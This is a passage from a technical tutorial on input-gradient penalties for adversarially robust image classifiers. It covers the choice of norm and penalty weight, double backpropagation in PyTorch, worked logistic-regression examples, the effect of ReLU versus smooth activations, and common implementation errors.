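Both approaches are still in use. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues chose the loss gradient as the cleanest formulation and came within five percentage points of adversarial training on ImageNet. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) compares a new norm of the input-output Jacobian with the Frobenius and other norms, with the aim of improving robustness.

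The loss gradient is a reasonable first choice, but its penalty can fall during training because the network is growing more confident, even if it is not getting flatter. Dividing ‖g‖ by 1 − pₜ removes this confidence factor and leaves the average slope from the start of this section. The quotient is also the norm of the input gradient of the negative log-odds, log((1 − pₜ)/pₜ). *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) finds the same factor 1 − pₜ in the weight gradients of language models and notes that the log-odds version preserves the signal from confident predictions. Penalizing the quotient would give a one-pass penalty that does not fade with confidence, but neither Ross and Doshi-Velez nor Varga and colleagues tried it.

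In the table, K is the number of classes, u is the uniform label and r is the random vector. The passes listed are those needed to compute the gradient and exclude the later pass that differentiates the penalty.

| Gradient of | Formula | Backward passes | When the penalty acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss for the true label | Jᵀ(p − y) | 1 | On errors and uncertain images; fades as pₜ nears 1 |
| Cross-entropy against a uniform label | Jᵀ(p − u) | 1 | On confident images; zero when all classes are equally likely |
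| Each softmax probability | (diag(p) − ppᵀ)J | K | On uncertain images; fades on confident ones, right or wrong |
| Each logit | J | K | On all images, whatever the confidence |
| Random mix of logits | Jᵀr | 1 | On all images; matches the squared Frobenius penalty on average |

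## Choosing the norm and the strength of the penalty

Penalising the loss gradient g requires choosing a norm, which turns g into a single number, and a penalty weight λ. Both depend on the attack the model should withstand. The norm of the perturbation budget determines the norm of the penalty, and the size of the budget gives a first guess at λ.

### How much an attack can add to the loss

To first order, an attacker who changes the input by a vector δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε raises the loss by g · δ, and the largest possible increase depends on p.

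Under an l-infinity budget, no product gᵢδᵢ can exceed ε|gᵢ|, so the sum is at most ε‖g‖₁. The FGSM step reaches this limit.

Under an l2 budget, a large change to one pixel leaves less of the budget for the others. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives g · δ ≤ ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε‖g‖₂. The attacker reaches this limit by moving along the gradient, with δ = εg/‖g‖₂.

Hölder's inequality extends this to every p from 1 to infinity:

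largest g · δ = ε‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The best attack gives δᵢ the sign of gᵢ and a size proportional to |gᵢ|^(q − 1). The lq norm is the dual of the lp norm, with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so p = ∞ gives q = 1 and p = 2 gives q = 2. A defence against l∞ attacks therefore calls for an l1 penalty, and a defence against l2 attacks calls for an l2 penalty.

The gradient g = (4, −2, 2, 1) has an l1 norm of 9, an l2 norm of 5 and a largest entry of 4. With ε = 0.1, the best attacks are as follows.

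| Norm of the budget | Best change δ | First-order rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 |
| l2 | (0.08, −0.04, 0.04, 0.02) | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 |
| l1 | (0.1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 |

If an attacker with the l-infinity budget moved along the gradient instead of its signs, the largest allowed perturbation would be (0.1, −0.05, 0.05, 0.025), which raises the loss by only 0.625. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also found that sign steps did more damage on ImageNet. PGD with 100 sign steps left their penalized network 54% accurate, while PGD along the l2 direction, within the same l-infinity limit, left it 65% accurate.

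A penalty whose norm doesn't match the attack can be the same for two gradients even when one helps the attacker much more. The vectors (5, 0, 0, 0) and (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5) both have an l2 norm of 5, so an l2 penalty is the same for both. Their l1 norms are 5 and 10, so an l-infinity attacker gains twice as much from the second. The squared l2 norm also puts little pressure on small entries, because its derivative with respect to gᵢ is 2gᵢ. The l1 norm has a derivative of plus or minus 1 for every nonzero entry, so it also shrinks the many small entries that add up under an l-infinity attack.

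### The link between λ and ε

The earlier calculation for FGSM training holds for any norm. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, for small ε, averaging the clean loss and the loss after the strongest attack of size ε gives L + (ε/2)‖g‖_q, up to terms that shrink faster than ε. Mądry and colleagues train on attacked images alone, which doubles the penalty weight to ε. Adversarial training usually treats the perturbation as a constant when computing the weight gradient, although the perturbation also depends on the weights. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tried differentiating through the perturbation and found no significant difference except longer computing time.

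*Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) also interprets the average gradient norm over the data as the penalty that one-step adversarial training produces. Its full objective adds a penalty on the maximum gradient norm, which its proofs about generalization require. For defence against attacks, it uses only the average.

The link weakens as ε grows. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) replaces the search for an attack with a penalty along a few sensitive input directions. In its tests with 784 input values, removing seven such directions from the perturbations eliminated about two thirds of the adversarial effect, while removing seven random directions eliminated almost none. But the method is designed for small l2 perturbations, and multi-step adversarial training does substantially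 better at large budgets.

### Squared and unsquared norms

A hard budget leads to the unsquared norm, because an attacker who can move at most a distance ε can raise the loss by at most ε‖g‖ to first order. Finlay and Oberman write δ for the budget and print this term as (1/δ)‖g‖. This must be a slip for δ‖g‖, because the printed penalty would weaken as the budget grew.

They prefer a softer constraint, in which the attacker may choose a perturbation v of any size but incurs a penalty of ‖v‖²/(2δ). A larger δ reduces this penalty, so δ no longer sets a maximum size. They prefer this because a hard limit covers only one scale, so training can ignore an image that is safe within the limit but fails just outside it.

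The soft constraint leads to a squared norm. Write r for the size of v and ‖g‖ for the dual norm of the gradient, and suppose that the curvature of the loss adds at most ½Cr² to the first-order estimate. The attacker's net gain is then at most

r‖g‖ + ½Cr² − r²/(2δ)

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives r = δ‖g‖/(1 − δC). Substituting this back gives a largest net gain of

½ · δ/(1 − δC) · ‖g‖²

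This is the penalty (λ/2)‖g‖² with λ = δ/(1 − δC). For δ = 0.1, λ is 0.1 if the loss has no curvature, 0.2 if C = 5 and 1 if C = 9. The derivation requires δC < 1. Beyond that point the loss from curvature can grow faster than the cost, and the bound is infinite. (Finlay and Oberman write the curvature term as C‖v‖², without the half. That version would give δ/(1 − 2δC), so the λ they state fits ½C‖v‖².)

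The formula justifies squaring the norm but doesn't help much in choosing λ, because C is the largest curvature over all inputs and nobody can compute it for a real network. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured an average curvature on ImageNet of about a million for an ordinary Swin Transformer, an attention-based image classifier, and 0.79 for one trained with an input-gradient penalty. At the ordinary network's curvature, δ would have to be below about 0.000001. The derivation also assumes a twice-differentiable network, which excludes ReLU networks. Finlay and Oberman therefore absorb δ and C into λ, and they tried λ = 0.1 and λ = 1.

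In training, the two forms differ most on images with very large or very small gradients. The derivative of w‖g‖ with respect to the gradient norm is w for every image. The derivative of λ‖g‖² is 2λ‖g‖, which grows with the norm. If nine images in a batch of ten have a gradient norm of 0.1 and the tenth has a norm of 2, the tenth accounts for 69% of an unsquared penalty and 98% of a squared one.

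Real gradients are at least this uneven. The l2 norm for the ordinary Swin Transformer averaged 28.7 with a standard deviation of 93.8, so the average squared norm was about 9,600, compared with about 820 if every image had the average norm. A squared penalty on such a network would mostly reflect a minority of images with very large gradients.

The unsquared norm pushes small gradients toward zero more strongly than the squared norm does, because its effect is as strong on an image with a gradient norm of 0.01 as on one with a norm of 1. A squared penalty hardly affects the first image and leaves training free to fit it. The unsquared norm is also not differentiable at zero. The derivative of the l2 norm is g/‖g‖₂, which becomes 0/0 when the gradient vanishes and can fill the weights with invalid numbers. Adding a tiny constant under the square root prevents this. The derivative of the l1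 norm with respect to an entry of the gradient jumps between −1 and 1 when that entry changes sign, and squaring the norm removes the jump only where the whole gradient is zero.

None of these papers compares squared and unsquared penalties with everything else held equal. The unsquared form is the better default when the perturbation budget ε is given, because its weight has the same units as ε, so ε can serve as its starting value. The squared form is smoother and suits networks whose gradients are already moderate.

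### Why λ does not carry over between norms

For a gradient with d entries, the l1 norm is between 1 and √d times the l2 norm. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 input values, so √d is about 55. With the same λ, an l1 penalty can therefore be up to about 55 times as strong as an l2 penalty if the norms are unsquared, and up to 3,072 times as strong if they are squared.

Only a gradient whose entries all have the same size reaches this maximum. If the entries followed a normal distribution, the ratio on CIFAR-10 would be about 44. On ImageNet, where d is 150,528, the maximum is 388. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report average l1 norms of 37.4 and average l2 norms of 0.31 for adversarially trained Swin Transformers, which gives a ratio of about 120. This ratio is rough because the two averages come from different samples of images, but it suggests that real gradients are far more concentrated than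 normally distributed ones.

Finlay and Oberman partly correct for the difference. Their version for l-infinity attacks divides the squared l1 norm by the number of input values, so on CIFAR-10 their λ = 1 multiplies ‖g‖₁² by 1/3,072. Their training algorithm also multiplies the penalty by λ, while their objective uses λ/2, so anyone reproducing their results needs to know which one the code uses.

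The right penalty strength also depends on the pixel scale. If the same network takes pixels from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, every entry of g becomes 255 times smaller and the budget ε becomes 255 times larger, so ε‖g‖ stays the same. But a squared penalty needs a λ that is 255², or about 65,000, times as large to have the same effect. Many networks also divide the pixels by their standard deviation σ before the first layer. If the gradient is taken after that division, ε must be divided by σ as well.

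### Image size

Comparing attacks in different norms requires a matching budget for each. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues propose

ε_p = ε_∞ · d^(1/p)

An l-infinity attack usually changes every pixel by the full ε_∞, so its perturbation has l2 length ε_∞√d. The rule sets the l2 budget to this length. In the example with four entries, the matching l2 budget is 0.1 × √4 = 0.2, and the l2 attack raises the loss by 1.0, close to the 0.9 of the l-infinity attack. The table gives the l2 budget that matches an l-infinity budget of 8/255.

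| Images | Input values d | √d | Matching l2 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 28 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 388 | 12.2 |

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues justify the rule by a constant ratio between the length of the image and the length of the perturbation. Their extension of the rule to l1 attacks fails because the matching l1 budget on CIFAR-10 is 96, and the best first-order l1 attack puts all of it on a single colour value that can only range from 0 to 1.

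Their argument that larger images are more vulnerable starts from a single neuron connected to all d pixels. Standard initialization gives each weight a variance of about 1/d, so the neuron's output has the same typical size for any number of inputs. Each gradient entry then has a typical size of 1/√d. The gradient's l2 norm stays near 1, but its l1 norm is about d × 1/√d = √d. Under an l-infinity budget the loss therefore rises by about ε_∞√d. Under an l2 budget the loss increase also grows as √d, because the gradient norm stays constant while the budget grows as √d.

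Deep networks have many paths from each pixel to the output, but two factors exactly cancel the number of paths. Initialization gives the weights of each ReLU neuron a variance of 2 divided by its number of inputs, and about half of the neurons are switched off for any given image. The average squared gradient entry is therefore 1/d. The proof covers fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, but not residual ones, in which some connections skip layers.

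To test the argument after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels, which added no information. Clean accuracy did not depend on the size, but the l1 gradient norm on test images grew in proportion to √d, except under strong adversarial training. An unsquared l1 penalty rises with the vulnerability, so its weight λ can stay near ε_∞ at any image size. An l2 penalty does not rise with the vulnerability if λ is fixed, so λ should grow as √d.

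### Protection across norms

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested whether the choice of norm matters in practice. They trained many copies of a small CIFAR-10 network with six convolutional layers, some with l1 or l2 penalties and others on l-infinity, l2 or PGD attacks, varying the strength of each method. They then attacked all the networks with PGD at an l-infinity budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255.

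With their strengths rescaled by d^(1/p), where d is the input dimension, the l1 and l2 penalties gave almost identical gradient norms, vulnerability and clean accuracy. The networks' average l1 and l2 gradient norms lay nearly on a straight line, whatever the training method, so training that reduced one also reduced the other. This would follow if the gradient entries behaved like uncorrelated random numbers with mean zero and equal variance. The results were essentially the same under an l2 budget with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary. The slope of the line changed with image size, but not simply as √d, so a conversion factor measured at one resolution may be wrong at another.

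The conclusion that "the regularization-norm does not matter" may be too strong. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* tested VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 under white-box FGSM with a step of 2/255. The l1 penalty tended to give more robust networks than the l2 penalty, even though it did not make the gradients significantly sparser. But the experiment compared an unsquared l1 norm with a squared l2 norm, after rescaling λ by a factor of 100, so the difference in squaring, rather than the choice of norm, may explain the advantage.

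Finlay and Oberman also found that a defence built for one norm gives some protection against attacks in another. Their CIFAR-10 network trained on l-infinity attacks of 8/255 needed an average l2 change of 0.74 before it failed, compared with 0.12 for an undefended network and 0.81 for their best l2-penalized one. On ImageNet they used only l2 penalties, and measured top-5 error, the share of images whose true class is not among the network's five best guesses. The stronger penalty cut this error under l-infinity attacks from 90% to 53% at 2/255, but only from 99% to 96% at 8/255. They trained no l1-penalized network on ImageNet, so the poor result at 8/255 may be due more to the size of the attack than to the choice of norm.

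The cross-norm evidence is good for small perturbation budgets but limited for large ones. Once the gradient g is known, either norm takes almost no extra computation, so there is little reason not to use the dual norm.

### A starting value for λ

For the unsquared dual norm, a sensible starting range for the penalty weight is ε/2 to ε, with ε on the same pixel scale as the gradient. For an l-infinity budget of 8/255 on pixels from 0 to 1, this gives an l1 penalty weight between 0.016 and 0.031. An l2 penalty used in its place on CIFAR-10 needs a weight 55 times as large, or 0.87 to 1.74.

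The best value may well be higher, because the gradient at the clean image understates what an attacker finds nearby. On the enlarged CIFAR-10 images, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradient norms at the original images were on average only half as large as those in the surroundings. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used the objective

0.8 L + 1.2 (ε/σ)‖g‖₁

with ε = 4/255 and σ = 0.225, so ε/σ is 0.070. Relative to the cross-entropy, the penalty weight is 1.5 times ε/σ, or about 0.105. They then raised the coefficient from 1.2 to 1.4 and lowered that of the cross-entropy to 0.6, which increased the ratio from 1.5 to 2.3. This gained about one percentage point of robust accuracy and lost 1.5 points of clean accuracy.

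Setting the weight of a squared penalty also requires a typical gradient norm G. On an image with norm G, the penalty λ‖g‖² has the same parameter gradient as an unsquared penalty of weight 2λG, so a target weight w requires λ = w/(2G). With w = 0.031 and a typical l1 norm of 16, λ is about 0.001. On such an image, λ = 1 in Finlay and Oberman's algorithm has the same effect as an unsquared weight of 2 × 16/3,072 = 0.0104, or 2.7/255. G should be measured on held-out images, using a network that is already fairly robust. Without strong regularization, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw gradient norms fall on the training images and rise on the test images during training.

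Training is most likely to fail at the start. The ordinary Swin Transformer had an average l1 gradient norm of 3,892, which at a budget of 4/255 gives a penalty of at least 61. A network that ignores the image and gives all 1,000 classes the same probability has no penalty and a cross-entropy of only 6.9, so its total loss is lower. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that accuracy crashed if they used a non-adaptive optimizer or too high an initial learning rate. They used an Adam-type optimizer, which adjusts the step size for each weight, and a warm-up learning rate of 0.00001. Raising λ gradually from zero is a natural alternative.

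Too large a λ can also distort a network that does not collapse. In a two-dimensional example, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* shows that when the penalty is much larger than the cross-entropy, training drives the gradient to zero in some regions, usually near the edges of the training data. These regions matter little for classification.

After these first guesses, λ has to be found by search. The same work trains networks with a range of λ values, discards any whose clean validation accuracy falls below 97% of the normal level, and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on FGSM examples transferred from other models. The limit on lost clean accuracy is worth copying, but transferred FGSM examples are too weak a test for choosing between networks. It is better to compare their accuracy under white-box PGD on held-out images, at the perturbation budget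 that the final evaluation will use.

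## Training through the gradient, step by step

To lower an input-gradient penalty, training has to differentiate the input gradient g with respect to the weights. Double backpropagation does this by running backpropagation a second time, through the calculation that produced g.

### The procedure

One training step has four stages.

1. Run the network forward on a batch of images and compute one loss per image.
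2. Backpropagate from the losses to the pixels, which gives g for each image, and record every operation of this pass.
3. Take the norm of each g, average the norms over the batch, multiply by λ and add the result to the average loss.
4. Backpropagate from this total to the weights, back through stage 2 and then through stage 1, and update the weights as usual.

Stage 2 differs from ordinary training in recording the backward pass. Automatic differentiation software builds a graph of the operations in the forward pass so it can retrace them backwards, but it normally builds no graph of the backward pass because ordinary training never differentiates it. Without that graph, the input gradient is a list of numbers with no link to the weights, and stage 4 has no way to change it.

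Etmann describes the recorded calculation as a network of twice the depth, with the forward pass as its first half and the backward pass as its second. Stage 4 is then ordinary backpropagation through this longer network, a view he traces to Drucker and Le Cun's 1992 article. He also proves that the longer network needs no new kinds of operation. For a convolutional network, the three routines used in ordinary training (convolution, transposed convolution and the routine for the filter gradients) are enough for the penalty too.

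In PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, the whole procedure takes six lines. This version penalizes the l1 norm.

```
x.requires_grad_(True)
loss = cross_entropy(model(x), y, reduction="none")
g = torch.autograd.grad(loss.sum(), x, create_graph=True)[0]
penalty = g.flatten(1).abs().sum(1)
total = (loss + lam * penalty).mean()
total.backward()
```

The second line keeps one loss per image instead of averaging them. The third line differentiates the sum of the losses. Each image's loss depends only on its own pixels, so each image's part of the result is its own gradient. Setting `create_graph=True` makes PyTorch record the backward pass. The fourth line computes one norm per image, and only the fifth averages over the batch.

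Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, use almost the same code to try to stop a model from relying on an unwanted concept, such as the background behind a bird. They penalize the derivative of the model's score along the direction in its internal activations that represents the concept.

### One direction instead of a matrix

Let θ be the list of all the weights. The mixed second derivative M is a matrix with one row per weight and one column per input value:

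Mₖⱼ = ∂²L / ∂θₖ∂xⱼ

Each entry of the matrix M is the rate at which one entry of the input gradient changes as one weight changes. By the chain rule, the gradient of the penalty with respect to the weights is M times a vector u, which has one entry per input value and depends on the norm used in the penalty.

| Penalty | Weight gradient | Direction u |
|---|---|---|
| ‖g‖₂ | Mu | g/‖g‖₂ |
| ‖g‖₁ | Mu | sign(g) |
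| ‖g‖₂² | 2‖g‖₂ Mu | g/‖g‖₂ |
| ‖g‖₁² | 2‖g‖₁ Mu | sign(g) |

For a network with a million weights and CIFAR-10 images, M has about 3 billion entries per image. Training doesn't require computing them, because Mu is the weight gradient of the single number u · g, with u held constant, and backpropagation finds the weight gradient of any single number in one pass. Fel and colleagues similarly note that their own penalty involves mixed second derivatives of the score, but the software never forms a matrix of them.

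Holding the direction u constant introduces no error, even though u also depends on the weights. This is because u is the best first-order attack of size 1 from the previous section, the one that makes u · g largest, and at a maximum a small change in u has no first-order effect. A program can therefore also compute g, detach u from the graph and differentiate u · g, with the same result. Fel and colleagues compute such a product in a single forward-mode pass, which carries the derivative along with the activations. They know the direction in advance, whereas an input-gradient penalty first needs an ordinary backward pass to find u.

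The vector Mu also has a meaning of its own. It is the rate at which the ordinary weight gradient changes when the image moves in the direction u. With an unsquared l1 penalty of weight ε, the training step therefore uses

∇L(x) + ε M sign(g) ≈ ∇L(x + ε sign(g))

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The right-hand side is the weight gradient at the FGSM image, so the link between the penalty and FGSM training described earlier also holds, to first order, for each update of the weights. The approximation fails if the network's behaviour changes abruptly between the two images, and with ReLU neurons it can.

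### A worked example with two weights

Logistic regression is small enough to do by hand. Take a model with weights w = (2, −1) and no bias, and an input x = (1, 0.5) whose true class is y = 1. The margin is m = w · x = 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and a positive margin means a correct prediction. The loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) = 0.201. Write s for the probability that the model gives to the wrong class:

s = 1/(1 + eᵐ) = 0.182

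The input gradient is g = −s w = (−0.365, 0.182), and the squared l2 penalty is

‖g‖² = s²‖w‖² = 0.0333 × 5 = 0.166

The weights appear twice in this expression, directly in ‖w‖² and indirectly in s, which depends on the margin. The product rule gives one part of the weight gradient for each:

∇‖g‖² = 2s² w − 2s²(1 − s)‖w‖² x
= (0.133, −0.067) + (−0.272, −0.136)
= (−0.139, −0.203)

Training moves the weights against this gradient. The part that contains w pulls both weights towards zero, as weight decay would. The part that contains x pushes the weights along x, which raises the margin and makes the model more confident. Both parts push the second weight in the same direction, because raising it from −1 shortens the weight vector and increases the margin. They push the first weight in opposite directions, and the push towards a higher margin is larger (0.272 against 0.133).

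After a step of 0.1 the weights are (2.014, −0.980) and the penalty has fallen to 0.160. The squared length of the weight vector has risen slightly, from 5 to 5.016, so the step has made the model steeper even though the penalty is meant to flatten it. The step still gives some protection, because the distance from x to the decision boundary, m/‖w‖, has grown from 0.671 to 0.681. It has grown because the weight vector has turned a little towards x.

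As with the linear classifier described earlier, multiplying both weights by the same factor can also lower the penalty without moving the boundary. The two parts of the gradient cancel along this direction when the margin times the probability of the true class equals 1, at a margin of 1.28 and a probability of 0.78. The example's margin is above 1.28, so larger weights lower the penalty, whereas below 1.28 smaller weights would.

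With the l1 norm, u = sign(g) = (−1, 1). The unsquared penalty is ‖g‖₁ = 3s = 0.547 and its weight gradient is (−0.265, −0.406). The full matrix M for this example has only four entries:

M = (0.116, −0.149; 0.149, −0.257)

The semicolon separates the rows. Multiplying M by (−1, 1) gives the l1 result, and multiplying it by 2g gives the squared l2 result.

### A network with one hidden layer

Most networks also have hidden neurons, whose slopes add a further term. Drucker and Le Cun derived this case in 1992 for the quadratic loss. With cross-entropy and an activation function φ, such as tanh, the forward pass is

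h = Vx + b, a = φ(h), z = Wa + c, p = softmax(z)

where b and c are biases. The backward pass gives

g = VᵀD q, with q = Wᵀ(p − y)

Here y is the label vector, q is the derivative of the loss with respect to the hidden neurons' outputs, and D is the diagonal matrix of slopes φ′(h).

To find the weight gradient of the penalty, differentiate u · g with u held constant. Let k = Vu, the rate at which the hidden inputs h change when the image moves along u. Then

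u · g = Σᵢ kᵢ φ′(hᵢ) qᵢ

Each hidden neuron contributes a product of three numbers, namely how fast its input changes, how steep its curve is at that point, and how strongly the loss depends on its output. All three depend on the weights. Collecting everything that reaches the penalty through h gives

η = φ″(h) ⊙ k ⊙ q + D Wᵀ S W D k

where ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry and S = diag(p) − ppᵀ is the derivative of the probabilities with respect to the logits. The weight gradients of u · g are then as follows.

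| Weights | Gradient |
|---|---|
| V | (Dq)uᵀ + ηxᵀ |
| b | η |
| W | (p − y)(Dk)ᵀ + (SWDk)aᵀ |
| c | SWDk |

These are the final gradients for an unsquared penalty, and a squared penalty multiplies them by 2‖g‖. In ordinary training the gradient of V is (Dq)xᵀ. The penalty adds a term of the same form, with the direction u in place of the image x. The terms with S describe how the prediction error p − y changes with the weights, so they correspond to the push towards a higher margin in logistic regression.

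The second derivative of the activation, φ″, appears only in η. It describes how a neuron's slope changes with its input. A tanh neuron with input 0.5 has a slope of 0.786 and a second derivative of −0.727, so raising its input to 0.6 lowers the slope to 0.712. Without the φ″ term, training treats each neuron's slope as fixed and lowers the penalty by other means. In a deeper network, Etmann's formula has one such term for every hidden layer.

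### What ReLU leaves out

A ReLU neuron has a slope of 1 when its input is positive and 0 when it is negative. Its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it is undefined and automatic differentiation software sets it to zero. The φ″ term is therefore zero for every image. The neuron's slope can still change, but only by jumping between 0 and 1.

Suppose a network has one neuron and the output f(x) = 3 max(0, x + b), and we penalize the squared slope of the output at x = 1. When b is above −1, the neuron is on, the slope is 3 and the penalty is 9. When b is below −1, the neuron is off and the penalty is 0. At b = −0.9, lowering b by a little more than 0.1 would remove the penalty, but the derivative of the penalty with respect to b is zero, so gradient descent on the penalty does not change b. If we replace max(0, h) with a smooth function such as the softplus log(1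 + e^(10h))/10, whose slope here is 0.73, the penalty is 4.8 and its derivative with respect to b is 25.9, so gradient descent lowers b.

Etmann analysed this case for whole networks. A ReLU network divides the input space into many convex regions, and within each one the logits are a linear function of the image plus a constant. The Jacobian of the logits is therefore constant inside a region and jumps at its edges. Etmann showed that a penalty on the Jacobian is not locally constant in the weights, because within a region the Jacobian varies linearly with each layer's weights, though it doesn't depend on the biases. If the penalty were locally constant in the weights, training on it would fail at once. The Jacobian's jumps do carry over to the penalty.

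To see how much the jumps matter, Etmann trained a network with two hidden layers, of 8 and 5 ReLU neurons, to reproduce a sine curve from 1,500 points. He then varied one weight and one bias and plotted the derivative of the penalty. For a single input, the derivative jumped whenever a neuron switched on or off. When he averaged the derivative over 256 random inputs, the jumps were smaller and close together, making the surface "almost smooth". Since training uses batches, he concluded that the jumps do much less damage than they could, and he took this to explain why such penalties work with ReLU networks in practice.

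His argument shows that training won't be erratic, but not that it uses the right derivative. Suppose each image's penalty is a step function of some bias, with steps in different places. The average over 256 images approximates a ramp, but it is still flat between steps, so the software computes a derivative of zero. If changing the bias would lower the average penalty, the updates don't reflect that. For weights, the computed derivative isn't zero, but it also leaves out the jumps.

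One test suggests that the omission makes the penalty less effective. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, with ReLU and with GeLU, a smooth curve of similar shape. With an input-gradient penalty, switching to GeLU raised robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack by roughly 23%, compared with only 1% under adversarial training based on three-step PGD. The penalized GeLU network had almost the same clean and robust accuracy as the adversarially trained one.

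Their explanation is that the gradient of a ReLU network is not differentiable, so gradient descent on the penalty is not guaranteed to work. The formula for Mu helps explain why adversarial training suffers less, because it computes the weight gradient at the perturbed image, where some neurons have switched. The penalty uses only derivatives at the clean image, which for ReLU contain no information about neurons that are about to switch.

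*Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) provides more evidence from penalties on the gradient with respect to the weights, which also require differentiating through a gradient. Giving ReLU an artificial second derivative, a narrow spike around zero, helped the penalty work, while making the software treat GeLU's second derivative as zero removed GeLU's advantage. The GeLU experiment leaves the shape of the activation curve unchanged, so it isolates the φ″ term better than swapping activations does.

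*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) varied the maximum of |φ″| and found the best robustness when it was between 4 and 10. Standard GeLU has a maximum of 0.80. For the softplus log(1 + e^(βh))/β, the maximum is β/4, so this range corresponds to β between 16 and 40. The best activation is thus closer to ReLU than GeLU is, but still smooth. The best range could differ for an input-gradient penalty, since the penalty's updates use φ″ directly.

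### Penalties that never reach the biases

Fel and colleagues point out that if the last part of a network consists of ReLU layers and the penalty applies to the derivative of a score, the penalty sends no gradient to the biases of those layers. The derivative depends on the biases only through which neurons are on, and the software treats that pattern as fixed. Etmann had derived the same result in 2019 for penalties on the gradients of logits.

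This follows from the formula for η. For a logit penalty, a constant vector replaces p − y, so the term with S disappears. With ReLU the φ″ term disappears too, so η = 0 and the penalty gives the biases no gradient. It gives the weights only the part of the gradient that has u in place of the image. Only the cross-entropy then trains the biases, so their updates don't account for the slopes they switch on.

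With a loss-gradient penalty, the biases receive a gradient because p − y depends on every bias in the network. Within a linear region, however, a bias cannot change the Jacobian, so it can lower the penalty only by changing the prediction. If we add a bias to the logistic example, the derivative of the penalty with respect to it is −2s²(1 − s)‖w‖² = −0.272. Gradient descent on the penalty therefore raises the bias, which increases the margin without changing either weight. A logit penalty, which in this model is ‖w‖², has a bias derivative of zero and a weight gradient of 2w = (4, −2), so its only effect is to shrink the weights.

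Reaching the biases is therefore not an advantage in itself. On an image that the network already classifies correctly, the signal mostly pushes it to be more confident. Fel and colleagues note that in a linear model with a quadratic loss, the penalty vanishes at any exact fit, even one that relies entirely on the unwanted concept.

### Implementation errors

Mistakes in this procedure rarely crash the program. More often the network trains normally with a penalty that is far too weak or missing, which looks like evidence that input-gradient penalties don't work. The logistic example is a good first test because its correct values are known. The test puts four copies of the input into a batch, penalizes the squared l2 norm of the input gradient and compares the output with those values.

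| Code | Penalty | Weight gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.166 | (−0.139, −0.203) |
| Graph of the backward pass not kept | 0.166 | (0, 0) |
| Loss averaged before differentiating, squares then averaged | 0.0104 | (−0.0087, −0.0127) |
| Loss averaged before differentiating, squares then summed | 0.0416 | (−0.035, −0.051) |

If the graph of the backward pass is missing, the penalty has the right value and appears in the training log, but it has no effect on the weights. Two runs with the same random seed and different values of λ then produce identical networks. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025), which uses a gradient penalty to train the critic of an image generator, notes that the software must retain the graph through the norm itself. The mistake sometimes causes an error, because without `create_graph=True` PyTorch discards the forward graph after the first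 backward pass, and the second pass needs it. A common but wrong fix is to set `retain_graph=True`, which keeps the forward graph and removes the error but does not record the backward pass. Converting g to a plain number or detaching it before taking the norm also prevents the penalty from affecting the weights.

It is easy to average the loss before taking the input gradient, because most libraries average it by default. The gradient of a batch average with respect to one image is that image's own gradient divided by the batch size B. Squaring it divides the penalty by B², and averaging the squares over the batch doesn't undo this. With 128 images the penalty is 16,384 times too small, so λ = 1 acts like λ = 0.00006. As a result, the penalty seems to do nothing until λ is enormous, and the best λ changes when the batch size does or when the same batch is split over more processors. The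 unsquared norm shrinks only by a factor of B, so summing the norms over the batch gives the correct average.

The safe order is to take each image's gradient from its own loss, square the norm, and average over the batch last, as Finlay and Oberman's algorithm does. The order also matters for random projections of the logit Jacobian. *ROAD* draws several random vectors per image and squares the gradient for each vector before averaging over the vectors. Averaging the gradients first would partly cancel them, and with four independent vectors the penalty would be a quarter of its proper size.

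Dividing pixels by their standard deviation σ changes the units of the input gradient. If the code differentiates with respect to these standardized inputs without adjusting λ, then at the σ of 0.225 that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues use, an unsquared penalty is 4.4 times too weak and a squared one about 20 times.

The same mistake in the attack code is worse because it makes the defence look stronger than it is. A change of 8/255 in standardized units alters the actual pixels by only 1.8/255, so the accuracy reported for 8/255 is the accuracy at 1.8/255. The simplest fix is to make standardization the first layer of the network, so that both the penalty and the attack work on unstandardized pixels. Measuring the largest pixel change in a few attacked images will also reveal the mistake.

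Batch normalization breaks the assumption in the code above that each image's loss depends only on its own pixels. During training, a batch normalization layer subtracts the mean of the current batch from each activation and divides by the batch's standard deviation. Changing one image therefore changes the outputs for all the others, and the gradient of the summed loss with respect to that image includes its effect on their losses. In a batch of two images with one activation each, the normalized values are always +1 and −1, however far apart the two activations are. The gradient through this layer is then zero during training, and so is the penalty. At test time the layer uses fixed statistics, so the gradient is no longer zero. Larger batches weaken the effect but don't remove it.

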